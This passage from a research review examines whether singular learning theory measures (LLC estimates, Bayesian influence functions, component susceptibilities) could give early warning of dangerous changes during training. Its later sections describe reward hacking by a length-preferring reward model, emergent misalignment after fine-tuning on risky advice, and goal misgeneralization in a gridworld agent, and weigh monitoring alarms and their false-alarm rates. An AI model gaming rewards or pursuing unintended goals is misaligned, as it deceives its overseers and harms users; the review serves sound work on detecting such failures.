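The pattern behind this work appeared when Chen and colleagues used SGD to train a polygon network, which compresses six features into two dimensions. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. They call this pattern "opposing staircases". They could calculate the coefficient, λ, exactly on some of the steps. For example, SGD sometimes moved from a pentagon with a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7 to one with a loss of 0.0618 and λ = 8.5, which adds a positive constant to the output for the unused feature. The second pentagon has three more independent directions in which moving the parameters raises the loss, and each adds 1/2 to λ.

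The exact values are good evidence that the estimated jumps reflect real changes in degeneracy. However, the same transitions were visible at the same time in the loss, which takes almost no extra compute to monitor.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested the idea on a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and on a regression model with about 50,000. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, and divided training into stages at the points where the curve was nearly level. They then looked for changes in each model's behavior and internal structure. The table shows their findings for the language model.

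| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common longer sequences and begins to use the position of each token |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model gets better at using earlier text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

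The stages were fairly reproducible. The first four appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds, although the last stage split further in three of them. The regression model went through the same five stages in every run, and the researchers again found no significant change in the last stage.

This is good evidence that the LLC can divide a finished run into meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that important changes always show up in it, because Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes to match. They expect only large changes to be visible in the curve. Between steps 900 and 6,500, for example, the heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to pass information to each other, before there was any sign of the circuit in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

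If a developer had treated each boundary as a warning of an important change in the next stage, then in each model's main run, one warning in four would have preceded a stage with no known change. That figure isn't a reliable false alarm rate, because the last stage may contain changes that the researchers' metrics missed.

The boundaries also come too late to serve as alarms. If the LLC curve flattens without reversing, nobody can tell where it was flattest until it steepens again, and the smoothing uses estimates from later checkpoints. A developer could build a version that uses only past checkpoints, but it would be noisier, and the published boundaries don't show how well it would work.

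### Changes that the loss hides

Of the four boundaries in the regression model, the two at about 1,000 and 40,000 steps were obvious in the loss, but the two at 126,000 and 320,000 steps were not. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many of the weights that scale its internal signals also went to zero, which may explain part of the fall in the LLC over this period.

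A safety team would want to know if a model was getting worse on unusual inputs while its average loss improved. In this case, though, the decline began at the boundary near step 40,000, which was also visible in the loss. The LLC additionally revealed a later boundary, after which the disappearance of weights spread to earlier layers.

In the language model, the boundaries were harder to see in the loss. A researcher could have detected the formation of induction heads by directly measuring how strongly each head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. This test takes much less compute than an LLC estimate, but someone has to know about induction heads to think of it. The LLC is useful mainly because it can show that something has changed before anyone knows what to test for. Finding out what changed then requires other methods.

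The original LLC estimates for the language model took about 200 hours on an A100, a data center GPU. Hoogland and colleagues later cut this to about two hours per training run on a TPU, Google's AI chip, by using fewer sampling chains. Curvature is a substitute that takes less compute, but on the regression model, the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian showed only one of the four boundaries.

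Curvature, measured by the Hessian trace, did better in Cullen and colleagues' study of grokking. They trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 53, using 1,024 hidden units that each square their input. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated LLC and the Hessian trace both peaked before the delayed switch from memorizing to generalizing and then fell. The two measures diverged only after the network had learned the task, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise.

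The trace would therefore have been about as useful as the LLC for detecting when this network began to generalize. Accuracy on held-out examples would have shown the change directly. But the LLC and the trace need only training data, which would matter if nobody had examples that tested the relevant behavior.

Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC only for fully trained networks, so they could not use it to tell when a network switched from ridge regression to memorizing. Instead, they used a measure that takes less compute, the network's error on problems whose coefficients were not on the training list. This error fell as the network approached ridge regression and rose again as it turned to memorizing.

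That test requires knowing which inputs will separate the two solutions, but Carroll and colleagues also found a way to see the shift between them without such inputs. They recorded the outputs of all their networks on the same 512 ordinary sequences throughout training, then used principal component analysis to find the main ways the outputs varied. One of the two leading components closely followed the difference between ridge regression and memorizing. This method needs no posterior sampling, but it requires training many networks on different versions of the data.

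### Forecasting the outcome and its timing

To forecast a transition with the free energy formula, a researcher needs the loss and λ of a solution that training has not yet reached. Chen and colleagues could calculate these for their polygons, but Carroll and colleagues had to estimate them from other networks that had finished training. Networks that had memorized short lists represented the memorizing solution, and networks trained on long lists represented ridge regression.

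Their results match the theory's general pattern, but they were explaining an effect that other researchers had already discovered. Unexpectedly, the estimated LLC of the memorizing solution stopped rising once the list had more than 32 entries, perhaps because the networks had only partly learned that solution.

The formula would also have given false alarms if used as a warning. It implies that networks trained on long lists eventually switch to memorizing, but these networks had not done so by the end of training. The switch could come very late under the formula, but without a way to convert the formula's sample size into training steps, a developer could not have known whether to expect it during the run.

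In grokking, a network memorizes the training data before it learns a general solution. The formula's leading terms also cannot explain this order or its timing, because when both solutions fit the training data perfectly, these terms favor the one with the lower λ at every sample size. Carroll and colleagues point out that smaller terms in the expansion could change which solution is favored as the sample size grows. Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing to the dynamics of SGD, not to λ.

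Even the order of the two solutions is less certain than it appears. Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for their network's λ in terms of the modulus p and the number of hidden units K. The table shows the values these formulas give for p = 53 and K = 1,024.

| Solution | Formula for λ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, with the hidden units fixed | between ½·p·(2p − 1) and ½·p·K | 2,783 to 27,136 |
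| General, using all the hidden units | ½·K·(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

Taken at face value, these numbers imply that the general solution is more complex, but the explanation of grokking requires it to be simpler. The comparison is unfair because the formula for the memorizing solution treats the first layer's weights as constants and counts only the freedom in the output weights. The general solution could also have a lower λ if it used fewer distinct hidden units, but it would need 343 or fewer to get below 27,136. The claim that grokking lowers λ therefore depends on the estimates made during training, which do fall as the network generalizes.

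Other accounts of grokking do address its timing. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network stuck in a poor solution until the random noise in SGD carries it over a barrier in the loss landscape. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch size makes the noise stronger, and the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If the waiting time is exactly an exponential of that ratio, doubling the batch size would turn a wait of 1,000 steps into one of a million. Changing the batch size does not change the loss landscape, so λ stays the same even though the timing changes greatly.

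Some measurements also change before the network's behavior does. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) reports experiments on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. The weights moved mostly along a single direction during training. Curvature in the other directions increased by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalized. Blocking movement in those other directions prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner.

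*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a different signal, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its internal activity over the available directions. According to the paper, the network generalizes after this measure falls below a threshold. Computing it adds less than 1% overhead to training. Both signals are for grokking, where researchers already know what change to expect, but an LLC-based alarm would have to do better than these signals.

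### Reinforcement learning

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to agents that learn from reward and so generate part of their own training data. They replace the loss with the regret, which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward of the agent's current policy. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. They prove that the free energy near a policy is again approximately

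n·Gₙ(w₀) + λ·log n

where Gₙ is the regret estimated from n episodes and λ now describes the regret landscape. A simple policy with higher regret can therefore have more of the posterior than a complex policy with lower regret until n is large enough.

The episodes can come from different policies, provided each episode is weighted by how likely the policy under consideration would have been to produce it. The theorem assumes those policies are fixed in advance, whereas in real training each policy depends on earlier episodes. It also requires that no episode earn more than the best average reward from its starting position. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, but a lucky win in a game of chance would violate it.

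To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The network typically went through three phases. The table gives average LLC estimates from 25 training runs.

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
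| 1 | Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition the regret dropped and the local learning coefficient rose, so this pattern of opposing staircases also appears in reinforcement learning. The second phase is a small example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. If training had stopped in that phase, the mouse would have gone to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was always in the corner during training, the network never learned to look for it elsewhere.

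This is the closest work on the LLC has come to a problem resembling misalignment, and here the LLC distinguished the unintended policy from the intended one. If the estimates in phases 2 and 3 are normally distributed, a cutoff of 198 would misclassify about 6% of the networks in each.

However, Elliott and colleagues did not need the LLC to tell the phases apart. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly and inspect the policy in every state. One LLC estimate used five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, a total of 144 million episodes.

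The LLC also changed when the policy barely did. During phase 3, the LLC fell gradually in every run as the network came to represent nearly the same policy in simpler ways. An alarm triggered by any sustained change in the LLC would have gone off in every one.

Elliott and colleagues did produce an accurate formula for the timing of one transition, but it does not use the LLC. The number of training steps between phases 1 and 2 was approximately

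−180 + 688·α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

where α is the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, this gives about 990 steps. Lowering γ to 0.97 reduces it to about 740. The formula explained 99.3% of the variation, with errors of at most 9.1%. They fitted it to the runs it describes, so those figures don't show how well it would predict new ones. Still, a developer can know α and γ before training starts, which is more than can be said for the LLC of a policy that the network has yet to learn.

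### Deception, backdoors and emergent misalignment

Searches found no LLC measurements on deceptive models, models with backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behavior) or emergent misalignment. For reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, Elliott and colleagues give only a theoretical argument. A reward model may learn to prefer longer answers because that rule is simpler than a real standard of quality and fits the human preferences almost as well. Training a language model against this reward model would then amplify the mistake.

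Emergent misalignment would be a good place to start measuring the LLC. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers begins to behave badly on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports experiments of this kind, including one that fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the loss. Changing the learning rate schedule did not lead to a meaningfully different solution. The training loss was therefore already a useful guide to how misaligned the model had become, and the LLC would have to provide information that the loss does not.

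The change may also be sudden. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work by Turner and colleagues (2025), who found that models learned the internal directions responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of fine-tuning steps. The 2026 paper proposes that the gradient reaches its greatest size some time before the behavior changes. If that is right, developers would get a warning with little extra computation, since training already computes the gradient.

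### What a usable alarm would need

An alarm needs a threshold that someone sets before seeing the outcome, which is difficult with the LLC because its absolute value depends on the sampler's settings. Whether a rise or a fall signals danger also varies. In the grokking experiment, the LLC fell as the network learned the general rule, whereas in the gridworld the intended policy had the highest LLC of the three. A developer would have to work out the direction for each kind of change, probably from earlier runs in which that change occurred.

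Some other measurements do have explicit warning thresholds. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) studies networks that learn a general solution and later lose it, so their accuracy on new data falls. It uses WeightWatcher, which fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues of each layer's weight correlation matrix and reports the exponent, α. An α near 2 is ideal, below about 2 suggests overfitting, and above about 6 suggests the layer has not learned enough. These cutoffs may be wrong for some networks, but anyone can test them on a new one. The spectral entropy threshold is less convenient because it differs from task to task.

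The warning also has to arrive early enough to be useful. The lead time must cover the interval between checkpoints, the time it takes to estimate the LLC, and any further checkpoints needed to confirm a change. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model that Urdshals and colleagues studied, one estimate took about 3.5 hours. If the model's behavior changed an hour after a checkpoint, even an accurate warning based on that checkpoint would come too late.

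When dangerous models are rare, most alarms can be false even if the error rate is low. Suppose an alarm has the 6% error rate calculated for the gridworld, and one training run in 1,000 produces a dangerous model. In 10,000 runs, the alarm would catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous models and go off for about 600 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 65 would be real. Monitoring individual components increases the number of false alarms. Ji and colleagues measured 144 components at 154 checkpoints, for a total of 22,176 readings. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per reading would give about 22 false alarms in a single run.

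Finally, developers need to know what to do when the alarm goes off. They could run more behavioral tests, return to an earlier checkpoint or change the training data. Extra testing is worthwhile even if many alarms are false, but abandoning an expensive training run is justified only if false alarms are rare. The right response also depends on which solution the network is approaching. Stopping early would have preserved the more general solution in the regression experiment, but stopping the gridworld experiment in phase 2 would have left the network with the wrong goal, which further training corrected.

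Emergent misalignment offers a practical way to test all of this. Researchers could fine-tune some models on harmful answers and others on harmless ones, and use half of the runs to choose an LLC threshold. They could then apply that threshold unchanged to the other half and record how many harmful runs it detected, how many steps in advance, and how often it produced false alarms in harmless runs. Repeating this with the training loss, gradient size and Hessian trace would show whether the LLC was worth the computation it requires.

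## Tracing behavior to training data with posterior sampling

When a model misbehaves, its developers may want to know which training examples are responsible. Training-data attribution addresses the narrower question of how the behavior would change if one example counted slightly more. Retraining without the example would measure its effect directly, but checking a million examples this way would take a million training runs. Classical influence functions instead estimate the effect from the slopes and curvature of the loss. Researchers at Timaeus have adapted a Bayesian version to neural networks. This version estimates the effect from randomly sampled parameter values near those of the trained network.

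### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

The behavior of interest is an observable, any number that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test question. In the formulas below, φ denotes the observable and ℓ the loss on one training example. If training has reached a minimum of the total training loss, extra weight on the example moves the minimum slightly. The classical influence of the example is the rate at which φ then changes:

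influence = −∇φᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here ∇φ and ∇ℓ are the slopes of φ and ℓ at the minimum, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters, dividing by the curvature H gives how far they move, and ∇φ converts that movement into a change in behavior.

Suppose a model has one parameter w, predicts w for every example, and has loss (w − x)²/2 on the number x. After training on ten numbers with mean 5, w is 5 and H, the second derivative of the total loss, is 10. If one of the numbers is 15, the slope of its loss is −10, so its influence on w is 10/10 = 1. Giving it 0.1 extra weight should therefore raise w by 0.1, to 5.1. The exact new value is 5.099.

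The formula fails for a degenerate loss because some curvatures are zero and the inverse does not exist. Nearly flat directions are also a problem because they can dominate the result. Suppose both slopes are 1 in each of two directions, with curvatures 100 and 0.0001. The steep direction contributes 0.01 to the size of the influence, and the shallow one contributes 10,000. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to every curvature. The shallow direction then contributes about 1 if the constant is 1, but about 99 if it is 0.01, so the influence depends heavily on an arbitrary constant.

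Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues list further problems in *Under the Influence* (2026). Developers rarely train networks all the way to a minimum, and damping shifts the estimate away from the effect of removing an example, which itself varies with the randomness of retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that influence functions in neural networks approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response. Roughly, this is the effect of changing one example's weight while keeping the network's parameters and its other predictions close to what they were.

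Size is a separate obstacle. The Hessian of a network with 2 million parameters has 4 trillion entries, so researchers approximate it.

| Method | How it handles curvature |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices |
| TRAK | Compresses the gradients by random projection, then corrects for correlations among them |
| TrackStar | Refines TRAK's approach for the pretraining data of large language models |
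| GradSim | Ignores curvature and compares the gradients directly |

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, whereas EK-FAC's two smaller matrices have 2 million in total. More data cannot remove the error from this approximation, because the real curvature may not have the form EK-FAC assumes.

### The derivative of a posterior average

The Bayesian version asks how the posterior average of φ changes, so it doesn't need a unique minimum. Give the example extra weight h. At inverse temperature β, this multiplies the posterior probability of each parameter setting by exp(−βhℓ), up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The new average is

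E_h[φ] = E[φ · exp(−βhℓ)] / E[exp(−βhℓ)]

For small h, exp(−βhℓ) is approximately 1 − βhℓ. Substituting this gives

E_h[φ] ≈ (E[φ] − βh·E[φℓ]) / (1 − βh·E[ℓ]) ≈ E[φ] − βh·(E[φℓ] − E[φ]·E[ℓ])

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ℓ, so the derivative at h = 0 is

−β · Cov[φ, ℓ]

This is the Bayesian influence function (BIF). Researchers often leave out the constant β. The covariance is taken over the original posterior, so one set of samples gives the influence of every example without retraining.

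If three posterior draws have φ = (1, 2, 3) and ℓ = (3, 2, 1), both means are 2 and the products of the deviations are −1, 0 and −1. Dividing their sum by the number of draws gives a covariance of −2/3. At β = 1 the influence is the negative of the covariance, +2/3, so upweighting the example raises φ. This happens because upweighting shifts the posterior toward draws with low ℓ, which have high φ. If φ is the loss on a test item, upweighting the example worsens performance on that item.

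The derivative is accurate only for small changes. With h = 0.1, the reweighted average of φ is 2.067, as the derivative predicts. With h = 2, the average is 2.85, but the derivative predicts 3.33, which is higher than φ in any of the draws.

For a trained network, researchers sample from the local posterior, which pulls the parameters toward their trained values with strength γ. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, show that if the loss is approximately quadratic, the leading term at β = 1 is

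−∇φᵀ · (H + γI)⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

This is the classical formula with damping. The Bayesian method therefore avoids computing the inverse, but it still requires choosing the damping, now through γ.

Bayesian influence can also detect effects that slopes miss. Suppose the test loss φ and the training example's loss ℓ both equal w², and the posterior for w is a bell curve centered on zero with variance s². Both slopes at zero are zero, so the classical influence is zero. But the two losses have covariance 2s⁴, so the Bayesian influence is −2s⁴. Upweighting the example keeps w closer to zero, which lowers the test loss.

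### Predicting the results of retraining

The 2025 workshop paper *Bayesian Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution*, by Kreer, Wu and colleagues, reported initial results comparable to EK-FAC's. The full version tests the method by retraining networks on random subsets of the data. For each subset, the sum of the included examples' scores predicts the retrained network's loss on each test item. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, averaged over subsets.

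Kreer and colleagues first used a ResNet-9 image classifier with about 2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They retrained it 100 times and repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds. The BIF and EK-FAC scored about the same, and both consistently beat TRAK and GradSim. The BIF did slightly better with small datasets and EK-FAC slightly better with large ones, though EK-FAC's lead was within the margin of error.

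The scores varied substantially between seeds. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the real effect of individual examples. The test was also somewhat indirect, because they computed the influences on a network trained for eight passes over the data but trained the retrained networks for only one.

The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, on 100 random halves of a Wikipedia dataset.

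| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's best score in a wide search over sampler settings was 0.110, half of EK-FAC's and well below that of GradSim, which ignores curvature. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect better samplers to close it. That is plausible, but language models are the systems the alignment program most needs to explain.

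Even EK-FAC's scores may not show developers how to change a model's behavior. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find fine-tuning examples that affected whether four language models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the behavior much more, and in the intended direction. It also worked better than rewriting randomly chosen examples, so the scores did identify useful examples to rewrite, even though they are meant to predict the effects of reweighting, which did not work reliably.

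A high score also doesn't mean that an example contains the behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They checked whether GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC (a simpler relative of EK-FAC) ranked those sentences highly, but did not test the BIF. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the pattern or state the fact.

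### Time and memory

EK-FAC has to estimate and invert its curvature matrices before it can score anything, and the compute needed for inversion grows with the cube of a layer's width. It can then reuse the result for any number of queries. The BIF needs no such preparation, but at every posterior draw it has to compute the loss on every training example and every query.

Kreer and colleagues compared the computing resources that the BIF and EK-FAC used to measure the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 queries. With 2,000 draws, the BIF needed 2,000 × 418 = 836,000 loss evaluations. EK-FAC's preparation used a million data points. For the largest Pythia models in the comparison, the BIF was about 100 times faster with the same GPU memory. EK-FAC's saved results took 41 GiB of disk space for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, whereas the BIF saved only the final scores.

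This comparison favors the BIF because it involves few examples and few queries. With a million training examples, 2,000 draws would require 2 billion loss evaluations. On the small image classifier, EK-FAC was about five times faster. The BIF was faster on the large models, but that comparison measured only compute. Nobody checked the BIF's accuracy on those models against retraining, because retraining them would have taken too much compute.

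The BIF is better suited to fine detail. Its samples already contain the loss on each token, so it can estimate the influence of every training token on every query token with little extra computation. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it linked words to their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals to their spellings.

TrackStar stores a compressed gradient for every example so that it can search a whole pretraining corpus. Kreer and colleagues report that others have used it with an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens, but its index can take up 87 terabytes.

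### Sampling error across many examples

Random error matters more as the number of examples grows, because some unrelated examples will correlate with the query by chance. The table gives approximate values, assuming that the draws are independent and that the examples' losses vary independently of each other.

| Independent draws | Typical error in a correlation | Largest chance correlation among 1,000 examples | Among 1 million examples |
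|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The image classifier experiment used 400 draws, but successive SGLD draws resemble each other, so fewer than 400 were effectively independent. If only one in ten was independent, the first row applies, and an unrelated example could easily outrank one with a true correlation of 0.3.

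All the scores come from the same draws, so their errors are not independent. An unusual draw can shift thousands of scores together, and adding up the scores of a large group may compound the errors instead of canceling them. With 400 draws, the full table of influences can contain at most 399 linearly independent patterns, however many examples it covers.

If the sampling chain is still drifting away from the trained network's parameters, the losses on most examples rise together, and unrelated examples appear to help each other. Taking more draws does not fix this. Kreer and colleagues discarded no initial draws in their main image retraining experiment or their comparison of computational requirements. In a separate sweep that discarded the first 100 draws, they found that scores on the image classifier were stable as long as the average loss had settled. They were puzzled to find few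 strong negative correlations between images, which this drift could partly explain.

The compute comparison also used an inverse temperature of nβ = 30 and a pull of γ = 300, the same settings Urdshals and colleagues used to estimate λ in Pythia-6.9B. At those settings, the sampled networks may behave quite differently from the original. Hitchcock and Hoogland's deep linear network benchmark doesn't resolve this, because it checks the average loss, and a sampler can get the average right while getting the covariances between examples wrong.

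### The loss kernel

The same calculation can show which inputs a network treats alike. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define the kernel of two inputs z and z′ as

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)]

Unlike influence, the kernel doesn't distinguish training examples from queries, and neither input has to come from the training data. A high value means the same changes to the parameters affect the loss on both inputs. The kernel is also directly linked to SLT, because the sum of K(z, z) over the training set estimates, up to a constant, the singular fluctuation ν, which appears in Watanabe's formula for the error on new data.

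If two tasks share no weights, the covariance between their losses is zero. Adam and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero, and the inputs formed one cluster for each task, with a small extra cluster for dividing zero. However, the researchers had given each task its own input symbols to encourage separate mechanisms, and they could not confirm that the network used separate weights.

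Zero covariance also does not prove that two mechanisms are separate. If a weight w is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the losses 1 + w and w² have zero covariance even though both depend on w.

On 10,000 photographs, the kernel of an image classifier broadly matched the categories of WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. It separated animals from objects and, within those categories, finer groups such as dogs and birds. The calculation took three hours on four A100 GPUs. Adam and colleagues describe the kernel as a way to generate hypotheses, since it shows correlation, not causation. They leave open how it relates to similarity between the network's internal activations, which other methods already measure.

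### Influence over training

An example can help at one stage of training and hurt at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, explain how a Bayesian phase transition could cause this. Suppose the posterior has probability p in one region and 1 − p in another. The covariance between two losses is then the average covariance within the regions plus

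p · (1 − p) · Δ₁ · Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in each average loss between the regions. This term is largest at p = 1/2, midway through the transition.

For example, suppose the covariance is 0.02 within both regions, and the transition lowers the first loss by 1 and raises the second by 0.5. Before and after the transition, the influence is −0.02, so each example slightly helps the other. At the midpoint, the extra term of −0.125 brings the covariance to −0.105. The influence is then +0.105, so each example hurts the other.

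Local sampling may not be able to detect this effect, because the samples stay near the trained network and may never reach the second region. The influence could still change from one checkpoint to the next, but explaining that change doesn't require the two-region formula.

Lee and colleagues tested their predictions on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. While the network was first separating animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about sparrows. Later, when it was separating mammals from birds, the dog example hindered this learning. Retraining without the dog example showed this pattern, as did an exact calculation, the BIF and the damped classical formula. Removing an example only while its estimated influence was greatest changed the losses on other examples more than removing it at other times.

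In Pythia models, the influence between tokens that continue a repeated phrase began to change at about step 128, peaked at about step 30,000 and then fell. This timing matches earlier findings about when the induction circuit develops. In a small language model, Lee and colleagues gave extra weight to repeated phrases just as the circuit began to form. Induction heads developed faster than when the extra weight came earlier. This is the most useful result for developers because it suggests when to change the data as well as which data to change.

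### Whether the method needs singular learning theory

The derivation of −β·Cov[φ, ℓ] doesn't use λ, the free energy expansion, or algebraic geometry. Wang and colleagues trace the identity to linear response theory in physics and its Bayesian form to work by Giordano and colleagues. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies the BIF and says it requires only the ability to sample from the posterior. As with susceptibilities, Vaintrob's objections to the expansion don't apply to the BIF, but the BIF's successes also aren't evidence that the expansion describes real networks.

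SLT explains why degeneracy is normal in neural networks and why a method that needs an invertible Hessian is a poor fit for them. But the classical influence function formula has another justification. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) considers the whole distribution of networks that random training could produce, and derives influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the training process, without assuming that the loss is convex.

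*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* offers a Bayesian alternative to posterior sampling. It replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a simpler statistical model, and its scores for single examples agree with classical influence.

If the geometry beyond curvature matters, the BIF should predict the results of retraining better than an accurate damped influence function. The BIF's small advantage on the image classifier with little data could reflect this, but Kreer and colleagues say errors in EK-FAC's approximation could also explain it. A clearer test would use a network small enough for the damped influence function to be computed exactly.

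The covariance formula is useful for more than test losses. If φ measures one component of a network, the formula gives the component susceptibilities that Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) use in *Towards Spectroscopy* to study internal structure. Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to trace a reward model's failure to a small class of training pairs.

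## What a component's response to data reveals about its role

Baker and colleagues use component susceptibilities to study attention heads. They estimate how each head would respond if a particular token became slightly more common in a particular context. Heads that respond alike may work together, and if two tokens provoke similar responses, the network may predict them in similar ways.

### Expression and suppression

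Let C be a component of the network, such as an attention head. Hold all the other weights at their trained values, and let φ be the amount by which the overall loss L rises when only C's weights move. This is the component observable. If ℓ is the loss on one token in its context, the per-token susceptibility of C is

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

By the covariance identity, χ is proportional to the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes as the token becomes more common.

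Suppose three posterior draws raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the token's loss exceeds the average loss by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The covariance is 0.00067, so χ is −0.00067. Changes that damage the head also make this token harder to predict, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If the excess fell from 1.2 to 1.0 instead, χ would be +0.00067. Damage to the head would then make the token easier to predict, which suggests that the head normally makes it harder to predict. They call this "suppression".

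In a network with 16 heads, each token in context has 16 susceptibilities. These form a response matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head. Baker and colleagues use principal component analysis to find patterns in this matrix, an approach they call structural inference. Each principal component links a group of heads to a group of tokens, so it can suggest what the heads do.

### Recovering the induction circuit

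Baker and colleagues tested structural inference on the two-layer, 3-million-parameter model whose heads had been classified in earlier work. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and analyzed the two layers separately.

The first principal component was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second component separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. On the token side, it contrasted repeated phrases with word endings. This split of heads appeared in all four training runs, although different heads formed the circuit in each. Random signs would reproduce a given split of eight heads about once in 128 tries, so eight matches across two layers and four runs are very unlikely to be luck. The third component matched known structure less clearly. Three of the five heads on one side of it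 predict closing brackets.

This is good evidence that the method can recover a known circuit. Unlike clustering heads by their LLC curves, it needed only the finished model. But the signal was faint: in the second layer, the component that revealed the circuit explained 0.39% of the variance.

The signs of individual susceptibilities are harder to trust. If a head expresses a token, removing the head should make that token harder to predict. Baker and colleagues tested two heads on two datasets and found a negligible correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss when they removed the head. They conclude that susceptibilities contain information that removing a head does not reveal. The result could equally mean that the signs are a poor guide to what a head does. The test can't settle this because removal is a much larger change than a posterior draw, and other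 heads may compensate for it.

The estimator may distort the signs. It averages φ·(ℓ − L) over draws in which only the head's weights move, but averages ℓ − L over draws in which all the weights move. In the example above, the average of ℓ − L was 1.1. If it is 1.5 when all the weights move, the estimate of χ rises by 0.02 × (1.5 − 1.1) = 0.008 to +0.0073, and a token that the head helps to predict would appear suppressed.

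Every head's estimate uses the same all-weights average, which could help explain why the first principal component is so uniform. Many of the tokens with the highest values are nearly certain from their context, such as the last part of "wavelength". It would be strange for heads throughout the network to suppress these tokens, but the loss on them can rise a lot when all the weights change. The induction result depends on differences between heads, so the shared average should affect it less.

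### The response pattern during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same small model through training. They compared tokens to cells in an embryo and susceptibilities to gene activity. At four checkpoints, they plotted tokens as points on a plane based on each token's 16 susceptibilities, using UMAP, a technique that tries to keep similar points close together.

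The points formed a long, thin body, because most of the variation was along the uniform first component. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the body thickened as repeated phrases separated from other tokens. The second component's share of the variance among these induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Earlier work dated most of the induction circuit's development to about the same period. The average susceptibilities of induction tokens had begun to change slowly around step 2,000, when direct measurements also show information starting to pass between the heads involved.

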